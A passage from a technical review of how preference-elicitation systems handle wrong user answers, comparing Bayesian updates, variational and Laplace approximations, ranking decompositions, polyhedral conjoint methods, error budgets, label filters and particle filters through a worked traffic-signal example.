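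Experiments with the exact posterior show the same weakness. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), after seven error-free comparisons, the Laplace approximation heavily underestimated both the average worth and its plausible range at one of the points tested. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) repeated the test with 45 preferences among 25 points and added expectation propagation, which replaces the factor from each answer with a separate bell curve. Neither approximation matched the exact posterior. Bıyık describes expectation propagation as more accurate than Laplace but slower. *DT-PBO* (2025) mentions both methods and a third option, which is to draw random samples from the exact posterior.

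*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), for example, still uses the Laplace approximation. It is probably good enough for ordering policies that the user has already compared. Underestimating the range is more worrying early in a session, because the system may treat a policy as settled when the user has answered few questions about it.

### A variational update

*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models the worth of an option as a sum of contributions from each objective. Each contribution follows a rising line with several bends, and a single list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 describes all the lines. The prior treats every such list as equally likely, and the choice model is logistic.

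This posterior has no simple formula either, so they approximate it with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists that add up to 1. The system adjusts the parameters θ of the Dirichlet distribution, q, until it is as close as possible to the posterior. It cannot measure the distance directly, since that would require the posterior it is trying to find. Instead it maximises a quantity with the same optimum, the evidence lower bound:

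L(θ) = average, over lists u drawn from q, of [log P(answers and u) − log q(u)].

The first term favours lists that explain the answers well. The second favours spreading the probability out, which stops the system from putting all of it on the single best list.

The computer uses random draws to estimate which way to adjust θ, and these estimates can be very erratic. Wang and colleagues make them less so by drawing standard Gaussian noise and passing it through a smooth function of θ, which makes it easy to calculate how changing θ affects each draw. On their first dataset, this cut the typical variance of the estimates from 7.35 to 0.02. An update takes less than a second, whereas sampling methods can need tens of thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues need this speed because their system simulates many possible future answers, and runs an update for each, before it chooses a question.

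The approximation must be a Dirichlet distribution, which limits the relationships between weights it can represent. Suppose the answers show that a user cares equally about noise and air quality, but not how much she cares about either. The two weights should then be positively correlated, but any two weights in a Dirichlet distribution are negatively correlated.

Wang and colleagues compared their variational method with hard elimination, which discards every preference function that contradicts an answer. They simulated users on eight datasets, with 20 to 80 comparisons each, and scored how strongly the inferred preferences supported the true ones across all pairs of options. Hard elimination scored slightly higher on seven of the eight datasets when every answer was right, but the variational method scored higher on all eight when 30% were wrong. Its lead was about 0.02 on most datasets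 and largest on one, where it scored 0.856 against 0.799. These results favour keeping probabilities over preference functions when answers are noisy, but real users will usually answer no more than 20 comparisons, which was the shortest session simulated.

### Rankings as data

A system can use a ranked answer in several ways. Suppose the user ranks three plans from best to worst as A, B, C. The system can compute the probability of the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model and use it as a single likelihood term in Bayes' rule. Many systems instead break the ranking into pairs so they can reuse software built for pairwise answers. They may use only the successive pairs, A over B and B over C, or also include A over C. The table shows the posterior in each case, with equal priors and β = 0.5.

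| What the system enters | w = 0.2 (true) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive pairs | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| One Plackett-Luce term | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| All three pairs | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Entering all three pairs from the user's ranking makes the system overconfident. If she ranks A above B and B above C, it follows that she ranks A above C, but the system counts this as a third independent answer. Her ranking is wrong in this example, so the double counting lowers the probability the system assigns to her true preferences to 0.01.

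Successive pairs look safer in the table but have another fault: a pair enters the data only if the user placed the two plans next to each other, and that depends on her preferences. Suppose this user, with her true w of 0.2, ranked the plans many times, making new errors each time. Her most common ranking would be C, B, A, which separates A and C. They would be adjacent in 48% of her rankings, and A would be ahead in 18% of those, although she would choose A over C only 11% of the time in a direct comparison. The system would therefore keep underestimating her dislike of A, however many rankings she gave.

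Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which ways of breaking full rankings into pairs are consistent, meaning that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, state the condition. A system that pairs the item in a given position with any lower-ranked item must pair it with all of them. Successive pairs break this rule when there are three or more items, while all the pairs from a complete ranking satisfy it. The proof assumes Plackett-Luce rankings, but a similar bias should arise with Gaussian errors, because such errors also make some pairs more likely to be neighbours than others.

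Treating all the pairs in a ranking as independent can therefore give a good estimate but misstate its uncertainty. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) finds that, for complete rankings, this performs about as well as fitting each ranking whole. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows that fitting each ranking whole has lower variance once there is a lot of data. Both results concern the best estimate from many rankings. A system with one ranking from one user also has to measure the uncertainty of its estimate, and the single Plackett-Luce term is better for that.

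*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gets independent pairs by using each item only once. This discards most of the ranking, since ten items yield only 5 of 45 possible pairs, and three plans yield only one. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) allows a different weight for each pair of positions, so designers can reduce the influence of overlapping pairs.

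For a complete ranking, the Plackett-Luce term is easy to compute, so there is little reason to break the ranking into pairs. Incomplete orderings are harder because the exact probability is a sum over every ranking that fits the user's answer. If a user sorts ten policies into five good ones and five bad ones, that sum has 14,400 terms. Khetan and Oh explain that using pairs avoids this sum, but that extracting every pair and weighting them equally can give the wrong estimate even with unlimited data. They instead find the items that clearly split the rest into better and worse, pair each of these with everything below it, and choose the weights according to the structure of the data.

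### Do rankings lead to better choices?

Zintgraf and colleagues tested pairwise comparisons against rankings in simulation, with online participants and with Amsterdam's traffic experts. Their system uses a Gaussian process with the Laplace approximation and converts each ranking into successive pairs.

The simulated users had five objectives. For each objective, a randomly chosen curve, either a stack of S-shaped steps or a cubic, determined its contribution to a policy's worth. Before each answer, the researchers added a random error to the user's view of every policy's worth, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the pairwise format, the user compared the winner of the last comparison with a new policy. In the ranking format, she added the new policy to her existing list and could reorder the rest. In two other formats, she either grouped the policies by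 quality or ranked only the top few and grouped the others. The researchers ran each setting 100 times and tracked the true worth of the policy the system currently rated highest.

Pairwise questions did worst at both noise levels, and the gap was clearest when noise was high. Full rankings generally did best, although under high noise they were not significantly better than the two grouping formats. Zintgraf and colleagues think rankings give the system more information about the whole preference function, which helps it choose the next policy to show. Pairwise answers give little information about how the losing policies compare with one another.

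The simulation also gave rankings an advantage they might not have with real users. The simulated user judged her entire list again at every question, with new errors each time. By the tenth question she had ranked 11 policies and judged the first two ten times, whereas the pairwise user had made only ten comparisons. Repetition averages out independent errors, but a real person who misjudges a policy once may well misjudge it the same way again. The paper argues that the extra comparisons cannot be the whole explanation, because rankings also reached a higher final worth, not just the same worth sooner. But averaging out errors could also raise the final worth.

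The advantage did not appear among the 50 people who chose between job offers, who did about equally well with every format. They had one minute per format and chose for a fictional person whose tastes the researchers had described in words, so the researchers knew each job's true value to that person. Participants most often felt that the system understood them when they compared pairs, but they liked rankings best and groups least. The task had three objectives instead of five, which may have left less room for rankings to help. Because participants answered according to someone else's tastes, the study can't show how people answer while they are still working out their own.

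The Amsterdam experts needed about half as many questions with rankings as with pairs, but the timings are hard to interpret. The first expert started with pairs and took 4 minutes 6 seconds, then 1 minute 43 seconds with rankings. The second started with rankings and took 6 minutes 14 seconds, then 2 minutes 37 seconds with pairs. Both took longer overall with the format they used first, presumably because they were still getting to know the traffic data. A ranking took the first expert slightly longer than a pair (13 seconds against 11), but took the second about four times as long (31 against 8). Both preferred rankings because they made the settings easier to compare.

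### A prior for the first few questions

A Gaussian process that starts at 0 everywhere gives no guidance on where to look first. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore started theirs from the guess that worth is the plain average of the objectives. In the junction example, this is the hypothesis w = 0.5, under which plan B is worth 6 and plans A and C are each worth 5.5.

In the simulations, this linear prior raised the worth of the chosen policy early in the session. When the system kept the prior for the whole session, its results eventually fell below those of a system that started from 0. Results were best when the researchers started with the linear prior and dropped it after five questions.

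Bayes' rule gives no reason to drop a prior halfway through, because the answers normally outweigh it in time. But for policies unlike any the user has compared, a Gaussian process returns to its starting guess however many answers it has. With the linear prior, the search therefore kept moving towards policies that suit a user with equal, linear tastes, which these simulated users did not have. Zintgraf and colleagues leave a more principled rule for when to drop the prior to future work, and dropping it after five questions may be too early or too late for another task.

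They also tried virtual comparisons, which the user never sees. For each policy, the system adds one answer in which the policy loses to an imaginary one with the best score on every objective, and one in which it beats an imaginary one with the worst score on every objective. For the junction, the imaginary plans would score 9 on both objectives and 2 on both. These answers add the missing information that higher scores are better. Unlike the linear prior, they did no harm when the system kept using them, presumably because they are true of any user who prefers higher scores on every objective.

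These tests of the prior used only the lower noise level, and errors were no larger at the start than later. They show that a temporary prior helps the system search, but not that it protects against a wrong first answer. The junction example suggests that this protection is weak unless the system also gives the first answer less weight. With the linear prior and the same Gaussian process as before, the answer "A over C" raises the estimate for plan A from 5.5 to 6.1, just above plan B at 6, so the system would still install the wrong plan. If the system also treats the first answer as half as reliable, the estimate for A rises only to 5.9 and the system keeps plan B.

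## How early errors distort the estimate

Suppose the signal-plan user answers four questions. She picks A over C, then C over A, B over A and C over B, so only her first answer is wrong. With β = 0.5 and equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the true hypothesis, w = 0.2, a probability of 0.44. If she gives the same answers but makes the mistake last, the probability is still 0.44, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the answers and their order doesn't change the product. The best-fitting w doesn't depend on the order either, because it maximises a sum with one term per answer.

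If the choice model is fixed and the questions and answers are the same, an early error is no stronger as evidence than a late one. The timing matters because the system acts on its estimate before it has all the answers. In the table, it installs the plan with the highest expected worth after each answer.

| Answers so far | Mistake first: probability of w = 0.2 | Plan | Regret | Mistake last: probability of w = 0.2 | Plan | Regret |
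|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | A | 4.2 | 0.59 | C | 0 |
| 2 | 0.22 | B | 1.6 | 0.69 | C | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | B | 1.6 | 0.79 | C | 0 |
| 4 | 0.44 | C | 0 | 0.44 | C | 0 |

The order of the answers matters if β changes with the question number, and giving the first answers a lower β is meant to have this effect. Order can also matter if the system approximates the posterior after every answer and then discards the answer, because approximation errors build up differently in different orders. A system that stores the answers can avoid this by refitting the model to all of them at once.

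### Too few answers to outvote the error

An early error does the most obvious harm when the session ends before enough right answers arrive to correct it. An unpenalised fit is an extreme case because it jumps to w = 1 after "A over C". The model then predicts that she would choose A over C again 97% of the time, when the true figure is 11%. This is overfitting, since the estimate fits her mistake and now predicts her next answer worse than a coin toss would.

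If the system repeats the question and she answers correctly each time, the fit moves to 0.50, then 0.40, then 0.34. It returns to 0.20 only after eight right answers, because at w = 0.2 the probability of a mistake under the model is about one in nine. The choice of plan recovers after just two, because Plan C is best whenever w is below 0.43.

Overfitting is harder to notice when there are more objectives, and Amsterdam's traffic experts had 11. If nothing restricts the weights, a weighted sum of 11 objectives can perfectly fit any answers to 11 comparisons, even random ones, as long as the score differences in those comparisons are linearly independent. An expert who answers 20 questions gives only nine more answers that could expose a mistake.

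### Discarding the truth for good

Hard elimination discards the true value, w = 0.2, after one question because the answer "A over C" contradicts it, and no later answer can restore it. The hypothesis w = 0.5 survives because A and C tie under it. The user then picks C over A, which eliminates w = 0.8, and C over B, which eliminates w = 0.5. No hypotheses remain, which at least shows that something has gone wrong.

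A system that picks its questions to suit the surviving hypotheses may never get this warning. Market researchers ran into the problem in conjoint analysis, a survey technique for estimating how much each feature of a product adds to its worth. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) proposed a way to adapt the questions to each respondent. The method treats every possible set of feature worths as a point in a space. When a respondent picks one product from several, her choice rules out all the points at which another product would have been worth more. The remaining points form a polyhedron, a solid with flat sides. The method takes a central point as its working estimate, then builds a question that cuts the polyhedron roughly in half across its longest axis. The set of possible preferences shrinks quickly, which is useful in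 a web survey with only eight or ten questions.

With a single weight, the polyhedron is an interval. After "A over C", the system keeps the values of w from 0.5 to 1 and estimates 0.75. To split this interval in half, it might offer two plans that trade one point of flow against three of comfort. The user's true w is 0.2, so she picks comfort, and the interval shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75. She picks comfort in the next two questions as well. The estimate approaches 0.5, the surviving value closest to the truth, and the system settles on plan B. All her later answers are right, but none contradicts the surviving interval, because the system never asks a question that could separate 0.2 from 0.5.

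Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, report that the 2004 questions improved accuracy over standard designs when respondents made few errors, but not when they made many. They think this is probably because errors propagate, with one wrong answer confining all later estimates to the wrong side of a cut.

### Questions and policies that follow the error

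A system that keeps all its hypotheses can still recover slowly from an early error if it asks the wrong questions. Suppose it always compares the two plans it currently rates highest. After the mistaken answer "A over C", these are A and B. The user correctly picks B, but A still has the higher expected worth, at 6.1 against 6.0. She has to pick B over A three times before the system asks about C, and then pick C over B before it chooses C. If the system had repeated the question about A and C, two correct answers would have been enough.

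The problem gets worse if the system also creates the policies it shows. Suppose the city generates new signal plans optimised for w = 0.8. They will resemble plan A, so the user might have to compare A with a plan that scores 8 for flow and 3 for comfort. The new plan is worth 4.0 to her and A is worth 3.4. With β = 0.5, she picks the better one only 57% of the time. Even a right answer is weak evidence, because it is only 1.35 times as likely under w = 0.2 as under w = 0.8. For "C over A" that ratio is 8.2, so it takes seven right answers about the near-copies to match one right answer about A and C. Once we allow for her mistakes, it takes about 37 questions about near-copies, on average, to match one about A and C. Both near-copies are also bad by her standards, and she can't show this by choosing between them.

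The system could keep including some policies very different from those the estimate favors. But if the estimate is right, this uses up questions on policies the user would not want.

Early errors may also affect a neural network through the point where its training starts. If a system trains one network throughout the session, each round of training starts from the state that the earlier answers produced. Unlike a penalised fit of w that is run until it stops changing, a neural network can reach different solutions from different starting points, even on identical data. Right answers should still soon correct the network's predictions about the pairs the user has compared, because the usual training rule makes the strongest corrections to predictions that are confident and wrong. Lasting harm is more likely in the features the network has learned, which affect its predictions about new policies.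 Retraining from scratch on all the stored answers removes this risk but takes more computing time.

### Allowing for wrong answers in the polyhedral method

The 2007 repair assumes that a respondent picks the best option with a fixed probability p, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With two options this is the constant-flip model. After each answer, the system keeps a mixture of two versions of its current distribution, one cut by the answer and one left whole. If a question has J options and divides the possibilities evenly, the cut version gets the weight

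(J × p − 1) / (J − 1).

For the signal plans, with two options and p = 0.89, the weights are 0.78 for the cut range and 0.22 for the whole range. After a wrong answer, the half of the range that contains the truth therefore keeps a probability of 0.11. After several questions, the mixture contains a polyhedron for every subset of the answers, including the subset that leaves out the wrong answer.

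The next table compares this approach with hard elimination. In this example, the first answer is wrong, all later answers are right, and each new question splits the range at the current estimate.

| Answers so far | Hard elimination: estimate of w | Plan | 11% error rate: estimate of w | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A over C" | 0.75 | A | 0.70 | A |
| One right answer | 0.63 | A | 0.56 | B |
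| Two right answers | 0.56 | B | 0.43 | C |
| Three right answers | 0.53 | B | 0.27 | C |

If the first answer had been right, both methods would have chosen plan C immediately, with estimates of 0.25 and 0.31, so allowing for errors does little harm in this case. The larger drawback is the computation, because the number of subsets doubles with every question and reaches 65,536 after 16. Toubia and colleagues deal with this by starting with the subsets that have the most weight and stopping at a time limit, which was one second in their field study.

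They tested the repair on simulated respondents who answered eight questions each. The respondents were either accurate or inaccurate, and their tastes varied either a lot or a little. For each of these four populations, the researchers ran ten sets of 100 respondents and measured the error in the estimated worths relative to their average size. For inaccurate respondents with varied tastes, the original method had an error of 0.778. Allowing for mistakes only when choosing questions reduced the error to 0.759, allowing for them only in the estimation reduced it to 0.648, and doing both reduced it to 0.645. So most of the avoidable error came from treating wrong answers as certain, and much less came from the questions chosen after them. The effect of early errors on later questions therefore seems to matter less than the junction example suggests, at least in sessions of eight questions.

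The researchers paired each of the four populations with each of four estimation methods. The new questions were significantly better than the old ones in 9 of the 16 combinations, and the researchers count them as at least as good in the rest. The average error was slightly higher with the new questions in four combinations, three of which involved accurate respondents. The largest increase, from 0.468 to 0.480, is a small loss in exchange for protection against errors. The designer also doesn't need to know the error rate precisely, since accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of assumed rates and got worse only when the assumed rate was close to zero or implied almost random answers.

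Evidence from real people is weaker. In a study of screw caps and corks, 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand each answered ten questions chosen by one method and ten chosen by another. They then ranked six cases of wine, most of them with a chance to win one, and the researchers correlated the predicted rankings with the real ones. Among the 1,728 people who answered both the new questions and a standard design based on pretest data, the new questions gave higher correlations in Australia (0.498 against 0.470) and New Zealand (0.457 against 0.411), but made little difference in the two American panels. Because of a programming error, only 204 people answered both the new questions and the old polyhedral ones. The new questions did better in that group, but not significantly. Allowing for errors in the estimation raised the average correlation from 0.350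 to 0.366, which was not significant either.

Hierarchical Bayes, which uses other respondents' answers to inform each person's estimate, did best overall, with a correlation of 0.411. It was also the best or joint best estimation method for all four simulated populations. Other people's answers can show that an early answer is unusual when the person's own answers can't, but they can also pull the estimate for someone with truly unusual tastes towards the average.

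### Penalties and shape constraints

In 2008, Abernethy and colleagues combined adaptive questionnaires with penalised estimation. This limits how far one answer can move the estimate, and later answers can always move it back.

In the signal-plan example, this protection reduces the user's loss after a wrong first answer but increases her average loss. With a strong penalty, λ = 30, the system installs plan B after the wrong answer, and she loses 1.6 instead of 4.2. If she had answered correctly, the estimate would have been 0.45, and the system would still have installed B, so she would have lost 1.6 instead of nothing. She answers this question correctly 89% of the time. If the system must choose after one question, she therefore loses 0.46 on average when it always follows her answer, and 1.6 every time when it uses the strong penalty. The strong penalty suits a user with w = 0.5, who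 likes B best and is equally likely to choose A or C when comparing them. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, leads to the same plan as following the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Chen and Liu note that work on polyhedral and worst-case methods has paid little attention to random errors in people's responses. They limit the fit differently, estimating a person's preferences over gambles by maximum likelihood but allowing only curves that always rise, never get steeper and never exceed a maximum slope. A wrong answer then can't bend the curve into a shape that no plausible user would have. In the junction example, the rule that more comfort is never worse has the same effect by stopping the unpenalised fit at w = 1.

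Such constraints do no harm when they are true, even if all the answers are right, but no number of answers can correct a false one. For example, a curve that is never allowed to get steeper cannot represent a user who insists on a comfort score of at least 5, because the value of comfort to that user jumps at 5.

### Error budgets

A system can also limit in advance how many answers may be wrong, as Bertsimas and O'Hair did in 2013. Suppose the limit for the user's four answers is one. The system keeps the hypotheses w = 0.2, which contradicts only "A over C", and w = 0.5, which contradicts only "C over B". It drops w = 0.8, which contradicts three answers, whereas hard elimination would have dropped all three hypotheses.

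Suppose the user had answered all four questions correctly, picking C over A both times. Hard elimination would have kept only w = 0.2 and installed plan C. With a budget of one error, w = 0.5 survives as well. Bertsimas and O'Hair choose the option with the best worst case. That is now plan B, which is worth 6 under both hypotheses, while C is worth only 5.5 under one of them. Because the budget allowed for an error the user didn't make, the user gets a plan worth 1.6 less to them than C. A system that minimises the largest possible regret would still choose C, because C loses at most 0.5 and B could lose 1.6.

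Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, limit the total size of the errors instead of their number. Each answer may contradict a hypothesis about the user's preferences by some amount of utility, but the total cannot exceed a budget, Γ. They argue that this is more realistic than counting errors because it allows contradictions only where the user has a slight preference. Limiting the total size also avoids the growing number of polyhedra in the 2007 repair. They developed the method for high-stakes decisions, such as allocating scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles.

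Limiting the size of errors protects against early mistakes when the user struggles to separate close options, but it can fail when she misreads the columns on her first question. If the true w is 0.2, the answer "A over C" contradicts it by 4.2. With Γ = 2, the system then rules out every w below 0.36, including the true value. A limit on the number of errors works better in this case because it counts the answer as one error, whatever its size.

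A larger Γ would keep the true value of w from being ruled out, but the system would learn less from correct answers. Vayanos and colleagues suggest setting Γ from the expected size of the errors. For the Gaussian choice model with c = 3.4, a Γ of about 5.6 is large enough for the error on one question 95% of the time. The wrong answer then rules out only values of w below 0.1. A correct answer would have ruled out only values above 0.9, so the system would have learned almost nothing from it.

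Vayanos and colleagues prove that asking questions doesn't improve the guaranteed worth of a recommendation if the system can recommend any blend of the available options and aims only to maximise worst-case worth. They therefore concentrate on cases where options can't be blended, and also study a version that minimises worst-case regret.

### Filtering suspect labels

When a reinforcement learning system trains a policy on a reward learned from preferences, a common way to handle noisy answers is to remove those that look wrong. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, collects preferences while it trains the policy. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes RIME as comparing each answer with the reward model's prediction and filtering out answers that differ too much, using a threshold that changes over time. RIME measures the difference by the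 Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a definite answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer.

A filter like this can preserve an early error. After the wrong first answer, Bayes' rule gives "A over C" a probability of 0.70 and "C over A" 0.30. If the user repeats her mistake, the divergence is 0.35. If she corrects it, the divergence is 1.22, or 3.5 under an unpenalised fit with w = 1. The filter would therefore remove the correction before the mistake. It can identify wrong answers only if the model is already mostly right, which may not be the case early in a session.

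Rajaram and colleagues tested another filter, Adaptive Denoising Training, on a reward model called the Preference Transformer. The filter removes the answers that the model currently fits worst. It removes none at the start of training, then gradually more, up to 30%. This delay gives the right answers time to shape the model if they are in the majority.

SARA relies less on individual comparisons. It puts all the preferred clips into one set and all the rejected clips into another, and discards the pairings. A network learns to summarise the sets so that random halves of the preferred set have similar summaries, which differ from that of the rejected set. The reward for a new piece of behaviour is its similarity to the summary of the preferred set. A bad clip mislabelled as preferred has little in common with the other clips in that set, so it should have little effect on the summary.

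The logistic model is sensitive to wrong labels. Each label pushes the estimated gap in worth between two options up or down. If the model already gives the right label a probability of 0.89, a wrong label pushes about eight times as hard as a right one. The same property helps the model recover from an early error, because a right label pushes hard against a confident wrong prediction. However, a filter for wrong labels is most likely to remove these corrective labels.

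The experiments used human preferences about simulated robots, with 100 to 500 pairs per task. The researchers flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers at random, learned from the resulting answers, trained policies and measured their returns using the simulator's own reward. They also tested DPPO, which trains a policy from preferences without an explicit reward model. The table gives normalised returns averaged over the six tasks in the main comparison, calculated from the paper's per-task results. Higher returns are better.

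| Answers flipped | Preference Transformer | With the filter | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

Rajaram and colleagues cite earlier findings that having 10% of labels wrong can do significant damage. In this table, 10% did no harm to the Preference Transformer on average, and its performance began to decline at 20%. The filter helped at 20% and 40% but slightly lowered the average when there were fewer errors. With no flipped answers, the filter's loss came entirely from one task, in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward and the training data include expert behaviour. The return on that task fell from 89.6 to 71.3, while the other five tasks improved slightly. Results on the hopping task varied so much between training runs that the loss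 may be partly due to chance.

SARA also fell furthest behind on that task when no answers were flipped, scoring 80.5 compared with 89.6 for the Preference Transformer and 108.1 for DPPO. Discarding which clip beat which removes useful detail when the answers are good, and the paper recommends SARA mainly for unreliable labels. DPPO is more vulnerable to bad answers, and its return on the same task fell from 108.1 to 28.9 when 20% of them were flipped.

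A distorted reward doesn't always produce a bad policy. On a walking task with expert data, flipping 20% of the answers cut the correlation between the Preference Transformer's reward and the simulator's reward from 0.50 to 0.11, but the return stayed at about 109. SARA's reward had a correlation of 0.81, but its return was no higher, at about 108. With so much expert behaviour in the data, even a poor reward was apparently enough to train a good policy.

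The researchers flipped answers at random throughout a fixed dataset, so these experiments measure how much errors matter in general and don't test whether early ones matter more. The "0%" data still contain any errors people had already made, because the figure counts only the errors the researchers added. The methods also need many answers. SARA needs enough preferred clips to find what they have in common, but after "A over C" the signal-plan user's preferred set contains only plan A.

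## Keeping several weighted hypotheses

In the signal-plan example, the mistaken first answer, "A over C", cuts the probability of the true hypothesis, w = 0.2, from 0.33 to 0.07. Hard elimination would have removed this hypothesis permanently, but at 0.07 it can still gain probability from any later answer that fits it better than the other hypotheses.

| Answer | w = 0.2 (true) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Plan with the highest expected worth | Regret |
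|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C (wrong) | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | A | 4.2 |
| C over A | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 | B | 1.6 |
| C over B | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.11 | B | 1.6 |
| C over A | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.02 | C | 0 |

The system chooses the right plan, C, after four answers. It nearly does so after three, when B leads C by only 6.00 to 5.99. This takes some luck, since a user with β = 0.5 gives these three right answers in a row only 55% of the time. The recovery is also fragile, because the system would go back to plan B if her fifth answer were "A over C" again.

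A single best-fitting w can also recover from noisy early answers if the system refits it to all the answers. But it doesn't show that w = 0.2 is still a serious possibility, so it gives the system no basis for choosing a question that would test that value. A weighted set of hypotheses shows which alternatives remain and how much weight each has.

If a hypothesis in the weighted set has a probability of exactly 0, it stays at 0 whatever the user answers later, because multiplying 0 by any likelihood gives 0. The designer therefore has to give a nonzero prior probability to every kind of user who might use the system.

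### An early error as a fixed handicap

Bayes' rule is easier to follow over a whole session if we compare two hypotheses at a time and take logarithms. For hypotheses h and g,

log-odds after the answers = log-odds before + the sum, over the answers, of log [P(answer if h) / P(answer if g)].

Each answer adds one term, called a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the answer fits h better and negative if it fits g better. For w = 0.2 against w = 0.5, the mistaken "A over C" adds log(0.109 / 0.5), or −1.52 in natural logarithms. Each "C over A" adds 0.58, and "C over B" adds 0.45. The total in the table is −1.52 + 0.58 + 0.45 + 0.58 = 0.09, so w = 0.2 finishes just ahead.

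The mistake is therefore a fixed handicap of 1.52. It never grows or shrinks, while the evidence from later answers keeps adding up. If the true w is 0.2 and the system keeps asking about A and C, the user says C 89% of the time, so the average gain per answer is

0.891 × 0.58 − 0.109 × 1.52 = 0.35.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that the two hypotheses predict. It is positive unless they predict exactly the same answers. On average, about 4.4 further answers (1.52 / 0.35) cancel the mistake. The user has a 71% chance of getting the next three answers right, which would be enough to cancel it.

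The handicap against w = 0.8 is larger, at 2.10, but the average gain per answer is 1.64, so the handicap disappears after 1.3 answers. This makes w = 0.8 the easiest hypothesis to get rid of, even though it benefited most from the mistake. The compromise, w = 0.5, takes much longer to get rid of because its predictions are less definite.

The rate of recovery also depends on the question. Comparing B with C gains only 0.13 per answer against w = 0.5, so cancelling the same mistake would take about 12 answers. The size of the handicap depends on the reliability the system assigns to the answer. If the system gives the first answer half the usual reliability, the handicap falls from 1.52 to 0.66, which about two further answers would cancel. An overconfident β makes the handicap larger than it should be.

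In the constant-flip model, where the user errs with probability ε, a wrong answer to a question on which two hypotheses disagree takes an average of 1 / (1 − 2ε) further answers to cancel. That is 1.3 answers at an error rate of 11%, 2 at 25% and 5 at 40%.

### Particles and resampling

When there are too many hypotheses to update one by one, the system can use a particle filter, which keeps a weighted sample of perhaps a thousand and works as follows:

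1. The system draws S hypotheses, called particles, from the prior and gives each a weight of 1/S.
2. After each answer, it multiplies every weight by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. It calculates the effective sample size, which is 1 / (the sum of the squared weights). This equals S when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.
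4. If the effective sample size is below a threshold, the system resamples. It draws S particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities equal to their weights, and resets every weight to 1/S.
5. It may then move each particle slightly, so that the copies differ.

*QUIVER* (2026) uses the first four steps to learn how much a user cares about each objective, with S/2 as the threshold. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) also uses a particle filter, and leaves the weights unchanged if nobody answers a question. This is the usual approach, although a refusal to choose can be informative, according to Drago and colleagues' argument.

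The weights become more uneven with each update, until almost all of them are close to zero and most of the computation goes to hypotheses that hardly affect the result. *On off-line and on-line Bayesian filtering for uncertainty quantification of structural deterioration* (2022) describes this problem in an engineering setting. Resampling addresses it by replacing the low-weight hypotheses with copies of the more likely ones. It also adds random error to the estimates, so a system should not do it more often than necessary.

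After an early error, the true hypothesis may have a low weight, and resampling can eliminate it. Suppose the system has one particle at each of w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and resamples immediately after "A over C". The probability that all three draws miss w = 0.2 is (1 − 0.073)³, or 80%. If the other two hypotheses survive, the three right answers that would have led to plan C now make the system about 96% sure of w = 0.5. It installs plan B, and no later answer can lead it to plan C because no particle remains at w = 0.2.

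More particles help; with ten copies of each hypothesis, the chance of losing w = 0.2 falls to 10%. But when there are many objectives, even a large set may have few particles near the truth. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 particles are close to the user's real preferences, and she gives a mistaken answer that has a probability of 0.11 under each of those five and 0.5 on average over the whole set. Resampling then deletes all five about a third of the time. If she had answered correctly, the chance of losing all five would have been less than 1 in 7,000.

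The way the system draws the particles also affects which hypotheses survive. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) applies particle filters to rankings and pairwise answers, and offers independent draws and three alternatives with less random variation. One of them, systematic resampling, lines up the weights end to end and picks particles at equal intervals from a random starting point. With ten copies of each hypothesis in order, at least two copies of w = 0.2 would always survive, but with one copy of each, w = 0.2 would still disappear 78% of the time.

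### Preventing collapse

The simplest protection is to delay resampling so that right answers have time to restore the lost weight. In the example, the effective sample size is 2.1 after the mistake and stays above 2 for the rest of the session, so a system with a threshold of S/2, or 1.5, would never resample. If the system resamples its three particles once, the probability of losing w = 0.2 is 80% after the first answer, 48% after the second and 12% after the fourth.

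A system will usually have to resample eventually in a session with more answers or more objectives. Marques and Storvik (2013) note that repeated resampling can greatly reduce the number of distinct particles. This is especially serious for a fixed preference function, because nothing in the model changes the particles between answers. Without a move step, the system can't add to the hypotheses it drew at the start, and each resampling can eliminate some of them.

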